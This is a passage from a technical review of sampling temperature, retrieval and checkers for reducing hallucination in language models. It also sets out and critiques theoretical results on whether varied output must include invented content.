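The method works as intended in the top two rows, leaving the opening free to vary and nearly eliminating the wrong moon. But if the model's predictions are the same with and without the source, the temperature stays high, even though the model wrongly answers "Rhea" a fifth of the time. In the last row, the source raises the probability of "Titan" from 0.10 to 0.40, but "Rhea" is still more likely, so lowering the temperature makes the wrong answer even more likely.

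A related method can correct the last case because it changes the ranking. Chang, Cohen and Sung describe it as multiplying each token's probability by its gain from the source:

$$Q'(v)\propto P_+(v)\left(\frac{P_+(v)}{P_-(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the probability of "Titan" rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information between the source and the token, which Li and colleagues used to penalize "I don't know". Here it penalizes words that would be just as likely without the source.

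In Chang and colleagues' experiments, KL-guided temperature did better than top-k and top-p on conversational question answering and summarisation. Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024) found less favourable results in *EDT*, which compared it with fixed temperatures and their own entropy-based rule, using Llama 2 13B trained separately for each task. They combined quality and Self-BLEU into one score, the distance from an ideal point. On this score, KL-guided temperature was slightly worse than the best fixed temperature on three of the four tasks and about equal on summarisation. When they rescaled the score to the observed range, KL-guided temperature had a clear advantage only on conversational question answering (22.3 against 26.4, where lower is better).

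This comparison is hard to interpret because the best setting for summarisation was $\sigma=300$. At that value, even a large divergence of 10 lowers the temperature by only about 2%, so the method has almost no effect. In the one printed example, the method's five summaries are word for word the same as those at a fixed temperature of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues had raised $\sigma$ because at the original values, where the method was active, these models' outputs were nearly identical, with Self-BLEU scores above 90 out of 100. The method also uses about twice as much memory because it runs two copies of the model in parallel.

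Zhang and colleagues measured overlap with reference texts rather than attribution, and the example shows why the difference matters. The article is about former Brazilian president Michel Temer, and the reference summary reports his arrest. Each of the three methods produced five summaries, one of which says that he has died aged 77.

### Retrieval and its failures

In most uses nobody gives the model the right document, so the system has to find one. *Retrieval-augmented generation* searches a database or the web for text related to the question and adds it to the model's input. An older method, kNN-LM, finds similar passages in a store of millions of examples and mixes the words that followed them into the model's next-token probabilities. *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) says kNN-LM helps with rare patterns and facts but criticizes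 the vast amount of text it needs.

The evidence that retrieval reduces invention is fairly consistent. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that it significantly lowers hallucination rates in tasks such as question answering when the search finds a correct reference. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, cites a similar result for well-trained retrievers, which help most on subjects outside the system's usual domain.

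The search can also find nothing relevant, and the model can misread a good document or cite it for a claim it doesn't support. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that rewording a question can also change which documents the search returns. Retrieval increased the number of questions that the model answered correctly however they were worded. But where answers still varied with the wording, the retrieved documents also varied more. Retrieval thus added a source of inconsistency that lowering the temperature would not remove.

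Some systems avoid unnecessary searches by retrieving documents only when the model's answer seems uncertain. Rowen, for example, compares answers to the same question across different languages or models and retrieves documents if the answers differ. This should catch guesses, but a misconception that the model repeats in every language would not trigger a search.

### Many attempts and a checker

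If a program can test whether an answer is right, a system can generate many answers and keep one that passes. Wrong answers then cost computing time but do no other harm. If $P(T)$ is the chance that one attempt at temperature $T$ succeeds, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts does is

$$1-(1-P(T))^K$$

Suppose greedy decoding solves one of two problems. At some higher temperature, each attempt succeeds 60% of the time on that problem and 5% of the time on the other. With one attempt per problem, raising the temperature lowers the expected number of problems solved from 1 to 0.65. With 50 attempts per problem and a checker, raising the temperature increases the expected number from 1 to 1.92. Greedy decoding still solves only one problem because it gives the same answer on every attempt.

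*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* measured $P(T)$ for four models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. The researchers typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly all questions, success fell steadily as the temperature rose if greedy decoding was right, and rose from zero to a single peak before falling if it was wrong.

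Since the peaks are at different temperatures, spreading the attempts over several temperatures can help. The best possible mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

Splitting attempts between temperatures leaves fewer for each question's best temperature. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time at the question's best temperature and never at the other one. Five attempts at each temperature solve each question 41% of the time. If an intermediate temperature succeeds 7% of the time on both questions, ten attempts there solve each one 52% of the time. As a rule of thumb, splitting is better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at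 the intermediate one.

A developer can choose the temperature from the number of attempts without knowing exactly how hard the questions will be. With ten attempts, a question with a 50% success rate per attempt is almost certain to be solved, and one with a 0.01% rate is almost certain not to be, so the temperature matters only for questions in between.

These scores assume a perfect checker. Programmers can often supply one by writing tests for the code. But on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers graded answers with the answer key, which a real user would not have. Without a checker, systems often take a majority vote or use a scoring model to pick the best attempt. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) report in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* that the choice of temperature significantly affects these methods too.

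Even a perfect checker doesn't make every temperature usable. In the earlier example of 20-token texts sampled from a distribution with a long tail of bad tokens, 12% of texts were clean at temperature 1, so a system would need about eight attempts for each good text. At temperature 2, fewer than one text in $10^{17}$ would pass.

### Why prose is hard to check

A story or an essay has no final answer to check against an answer key. Comparing it with a human text doesn't work either, because good texts differ so much. In Qin and colleagues' data, a human reply had a BLEU score of only 3.13% against five other human replies to the same message. Wu and colleagues attribute similarly low scores for human replies to the "huge range of possible responses to any comment". Majority voting also fails, because no two texts are likely to match.

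A program can instead look up each claim in a reference source, but such programs make mistakes. The one that Massarelli and colleagues used in 2019 missed most false statements.

A checker that tests only for truth also favours bland text. Suppose half of a model's outputs make no checkable claims and half make five each, and each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true. All the outputs without claims pass, but only 33% of the others do, since all five claims must be true and $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. After filtering, 75% of the remaining outputs make no checkable claims. A useful checker for prose must therefore reward true information as well as penalise false information.

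Training with a factual check can avoid this outcome. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved documents. The table gives the average number of claims in the model's biographies.

| Biographies | All claims | Correct claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 8.8 | 29% |
| After training | 13.6 | 8.6 | 63% |

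The biographies lost more than half of their claims, but the number of correct claims fell only slightly. In a separate comparison, the shorter answers had about the same win rate as before, which suggests that they were no less useful. The count of correct claims can't show whether the model replaced unusual facts with obvious ones, a change that raised the factuality score in Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The training removed much of the invention but not all of it, since five of the remaining 13.6 claims were still not correct.

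## Proofs that variety and truth conflict

Theorists have tried to prove that any model with sufficiently varied output must produce some invented content. The best-known theorems hold under their assumptions, but they still allow a model to avoid invention, in most cases by giving less information.

### Facts that occur once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Bad data and misleading questions therefore cannot explain any false statements the model makes.

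A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. To apply the idea to a text generator, Kalai and Vempala group together all statements that the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of human text. Its miscalibration is

$$\text{Mis}=\frac12\sum_B|P(B)-Q(B)|$$

where $P(B)$ is the share of group $B$ in human text and $Q(B)$ is its share in the model's output. Maximum-likelihood training favours calibration, because correcting a group's share would lower the loss. But calibration is a weak requirement. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would also be calibrated, and nearly everything it wrote would be false.

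The theorem depends on $M$, the share of training statements that occur exactly once. A classical result by I. J. Good and Alan Turing shows that $M$ is close to the probability that the next statement people write is missing from the training text. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of false statements $H$ in the output satisfies

$$Q(H)\ge M-\text{Mis}-\frac{3r}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

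Here $n$ is the number of training documents and $r$ is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. The main assumption is that the training text gives no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another.

In outline, the proof is that a calibrated model must assign unseen statements a total probability of at least roughly their share of human text, which is close to $M$. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

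Suppose the training text contains 2,000 statements of people's birthdays. They cover 1,000 people, 400 of whom appear only once, so $M$ is 400/2,000, or 20%. Another 10,000 people have birthdays that the text never mentions. With 365 possible dates each, there are 3.65 million unseen statements, of which 10,000 are true. About 20% of a calibrated model's statements are about these people, and it gets the date wrong 364 times in 365, so about 19.9% of all its statements are false.

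The formula itself guarantees much less here. With one true date for every 364 false ones, the term $3r/\delta$ is 0.82 at 99% confidence, which is larger than $M$. The theorem is more useful for facts with far more false versions, such as who ate what, where and when.

The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of invention. Most articles and books appear many times in a large corpus, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to them. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic either, where a model can learn the rule.

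In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, and in some cases this halved hallucination.

### Escaping the bound with a lower temperature

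Lowering the temperature also breaks calibration. In the birthday example, suppose the calibrated model splits 80% of its probability equally among the 1,000 known birthdays and 20% equally among the 3.65 million unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala use a similar two-level model to show that a much stronger bound is impossible. The table shows the effective number of different statements when temperature is applied to whole statements.

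| Temperature | False statements | Effective number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 1,300 |
| 1 | 19.9% | 8,500 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 185,000 |

At a temperature of 0.5, miscalibration is almost exactly 0.2, which cancels $M$ in the bound. The model now only repeats birthdays from its training text. It no longer produces the 10,000 true birthdays missing from that text, but this loss is small because they made up only one output in 1,825 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature adds variety without favoring true statements, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about valid outputs in general.

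Losing variety matters more in other text, such as stories, where most new sentences are acceptable but a low temperature suppresses them just as it suppresses false birthdays.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that breaking calibration is not enough by itself. They call the share of a model's output that is absent from the training text its *innovation rate*, $Q(U)$. If no true statement can have more than $N$ companions, counting itself, and $|U|$ statements are unseen, then on average

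$$Q(H)\ge Q(U)\left(1-\frac{N}{|U|}\right)$$

In the birthday example, $N$ is 11,000 and $|U|$ is 3.65 million, so on average at least 99.7% of what the model adds is false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and a model can avoid these errors only by saying nothing new.

Das and Srivastava's experiment with real text is less convincing. They trained simple n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that hallucination closely tracked innovation. But they counted an output as a hallucination if it could not pass for a review, so they measured incoherence more than false claims.

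A good training loss does not force a model to invent either. Kalai and Vempala imagine altering a model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes as before. The altered model is almost perfectly bland and hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its outputs. Yet its loss rises by at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, per document, which is little for a long document.

### Generation in the limit

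A second line of theory studies which outputs a program can ever produce, without using probabilities of facts. Here a *language* is any set of acceptable strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, imagine an adversary who picks a target language $K$ from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time. A program *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, everything it outputs is new and belongs to $K$.

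They proved that this is possible for every countable list of languages. The result is surprising because E. M. Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that *identifying* $K$ from such examples is impossible for most interesting lists.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how the program works. It keeps a chain of languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and outputs a new string from a language far down the chain. The target language $K$ eventually joins the chain, and every later language is a subset of $K$, so the output belongs to $K$. However, the program may draw from ever smaller parts of $K$.

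Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a program could avoid this loss. They let the examples be random draws instead of an adversary's choices. Write $S$ for the training examples and $G$ for the set of strings that the trained program can output. The program has

- *consistency* if the probability that $G\subseteq K\setminus S$ approaches 1 as the number of examples grows;
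- *breadth* if the probability that $G\supseteq K\setminus S$ approaches 1.

Consistency means that a program outputs nothing invalid, and breadth means that it can output every valid string it has not yet seen. A theorem shows that no program in a very broad class can have both for a list of languages that is not identifiable in the limit. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, and so all current language models. Consistency alone is easier, since the probability of failure can shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows.

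The proof uses a generator to identify $K$, which Gold and Angluin had ruled out. A program with both properties can output exactly the unseen strings of $K$, so anyone able to check whether a given string is among its possible outputs could identify $K$ by comparing those outputs with each language on the list. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this check is always possible for programs that write token by token. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a list of languages for which no generator at all has breadth.

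In one example, the target is either all whole numbers or all even numbers plus the odd numbers up to $k$, for some odd $k$. A program that only outputs new even numbers is always right, but it misses every odd number if the target is all whole numbers.

An adversary can defeat a more ambitious program by revealing even numbers and the number 1 until the program can output exactly the remaining even numbers. The adversary then reveals 3, waits until the program has again settled on even numbers only, reveals 5, and so on. Each wait must end, because the target might contain no larger odd number. But if the adversary continues forever, the target is "all whole numbers", and the program has wrongly excluded the next odd number infinitely often.

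### What negative examples change

The difficulty disappears if the program also receives examples from outside the target, labelled as such. It can then guess the first rule on its list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong rule misclassifies some number and is ruled out once that number's label appears. The program eventually settles on the right rule and can output everything that rule allows.

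Gold proved that a language from any countable list can be identified when negative examples are available. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to show that consistency and breadth are also compatible for every such list under the same condition. They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The support is limited because the proof requires labels that eventually rule out every wrong language, and people judge only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

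### Asking for less than full breadth

A program fails at full breadth if it misses even one string, so Kalavasis and colleagues relaxed the requirement to allow any finite number of missed strings. If a list is not identifiable, token-by-token programs whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing still cannot meet the relaxed requirement.

Later work asks what fraction of the target a program can cover. If $O$ is the set of strings the program ever outputs and $k_1,k_2,\dots$ are the strings of $K$ in a fixed order, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives the *lower density* as

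$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{|O\cap\{k_1,\dots,k_n\}|}{n}$$

The program that outputs only even numbers has a lower density of one half when the target is all whole numbers. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), some algorithm guarantees that density on every countable list, and no algorithm can guarantee more in general. The density of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original program can fall to zero. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) describes this result as a sharp answer to the trade-off for deterministic programs and a single order of strings.

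An average over the whole language can hide large gaps. A program that skipped the first $k$ numbers after $10^k$, for every $k$, would have density 1 but leave ever longer stretches empty. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, use a stricter measure that requires substantial coverage in every sufficiently large region. They calculate the best possible value for each target language and construct a family in which achieving the best value for one target requires doing worse on another.

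These theorems are worst-case results. They show that *some* target defeats any given program, not that ordinary text does, and they give no error rate for a model trained on a finite corpus. The definition of consistency also ignores how likely an output is. Without a cutoff, a language model can in principle produce any string up to its maximum length, so it has breadth but lacks consistency, even if only one output in a trillion would be false. Kalai and Vempala make the same observation about such models, which is why they set out to bound the rate of hallucination.

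### Generating is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier bound on error rates to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know". It compares writing text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. In the test for this task, half the texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can be used to classify these texts by accepting each one to which the model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of possible errors.

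Let $e$ be the share of the test that the model gets wrong and $V$ the set of valid texts. Without prompts, the theorem is

$$Q(E)\ge 2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-d$$

where $d$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the shares of human text and of model output that lie above $1/|E|$.

The proof handles the two kinds of mistakes separately. If the model accepts a false text, that text has a probability above the threshold $1/|E|$ and adds to the errors in the output. If the model rejects valid texts, some share of human text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put the same share of its output there. Valid texts below the threshold have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so errors must make up the rest of that share.

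The result covers errors caused by a model's limitations as well as those caused by unknown facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. On an equal mixture of prompts about "she" and "he", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A better model removes this kind of error. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably.

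For arbitrary facts, the new bound fixes the weakness in the birthday example. If each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and 20% of 100 million training examples each give the only answer to their question, then with 99% confidence a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

### When "I don't know" is the truthful answer

In the dialogue experiments of 2015, researchers tried to remove the bland reply "I don't know". But when a model has never read a person's birthday, that is the only truthful answer it can give. A score that penalises common replies, such as Li and colleagues' mutual information, would then favour an invented date.

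A calibrated model can still guess when it should answer "I don't know". Suppose people answer 90% of questions about obscure birthdays and reply "I don't know" to the rest. One calibrated model in Kalai and colleagues' proof copies those rates even for people who don't appear in its training data. It outputs "I don't know" 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.25%.

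In this case, the model invents fewer dates at a lower temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "I don't know" replies rises from 10% to 82%, and greedy decoding always produces that reply. This happens because "I don't know" is the single most likely reply, as stock replies are in the dialogue models. Lowering the temperature would not help if one wrong date were much more likely than "I don't know".

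Real models often guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

They blame part of this behaviour on how tests are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

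Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. The table compares two models that each know 60 of 100 answers. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. (For $t=0.75$ the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

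| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |

The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues do not test whether new scoring rules would reduce hallucination. A choice between answering and abstaining also does not fit long texts well. Their framework counts a biography with one false date as an error, just like a biography that is wrong throughout. A writer can also leave the date out or write "sometime in autumn", which is safer but less informative.

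Abstaining is still a real objection to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are models before post-training, and their bound applies only to base models that are well calibrated. A trade-off remains in the threshold $t$, because a more cautious system gives fewer false answers but also withholds some true ones.

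### Claims that go further than the proofs

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, calls hallucination mathematically inevitable for any architecture and any amount of training. For the first theorem, Mohsin and colleagues pair each model on a list with a different question and define the "true" answer to that question as something other than the model's answer. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

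This proves only that for any such list, some possible truth contradicts every model. The models could still be right about the actual world, where a person's birthday does not depend on what a model answers. The constructed truth is also computable, so a program outside the list could answer every question correctly. A model that replies "I don't know" still counts as hallucinating under this construction.

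The second theorem extends the claim to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof fails. It chooses which model to contradict on question $k$ by computing $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so each model is deliberately contradicted only once, as before. The proof is easy to repair with a sequence that returns to every model infinitely often, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, ..., but the theorem would still rely on a truth built to contradict the models.

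The third theorem concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, so a model restricted to "yes" and "no" must make infinitely many mistakes. A model that may abstain can avoid mistakes by running the program for an hour, answering "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" otherwise.

The fourth theorem is about learning $m$ unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error of at most $\epsilon$. It states that a model *needs* on the order of

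$$\frac{m}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$$

examples. The proof, however, relies on a standard result about how many examples are *enough*, which cannot show that fewer would fail. With error-free examples, a model can simply memorise each fact when it appears. If 1,000 facts come up equally often, about 11,500 examples are enough to see all of them with 99% probability, and the error is then zero. The formula gives about 115 million for $\epsilon=0.01$, before any constant factor, and grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

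Mohsin and colleagues also write that the mechanisms behind creative generation "necessarily increase hallucination risk", and illustrate this with text that is accurate at low temperatures and contains more errors at high ones. None of the four theorems mentions temperature or variety. When Pan and colleagues tested four open models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed how often the models recalled every documented answer.
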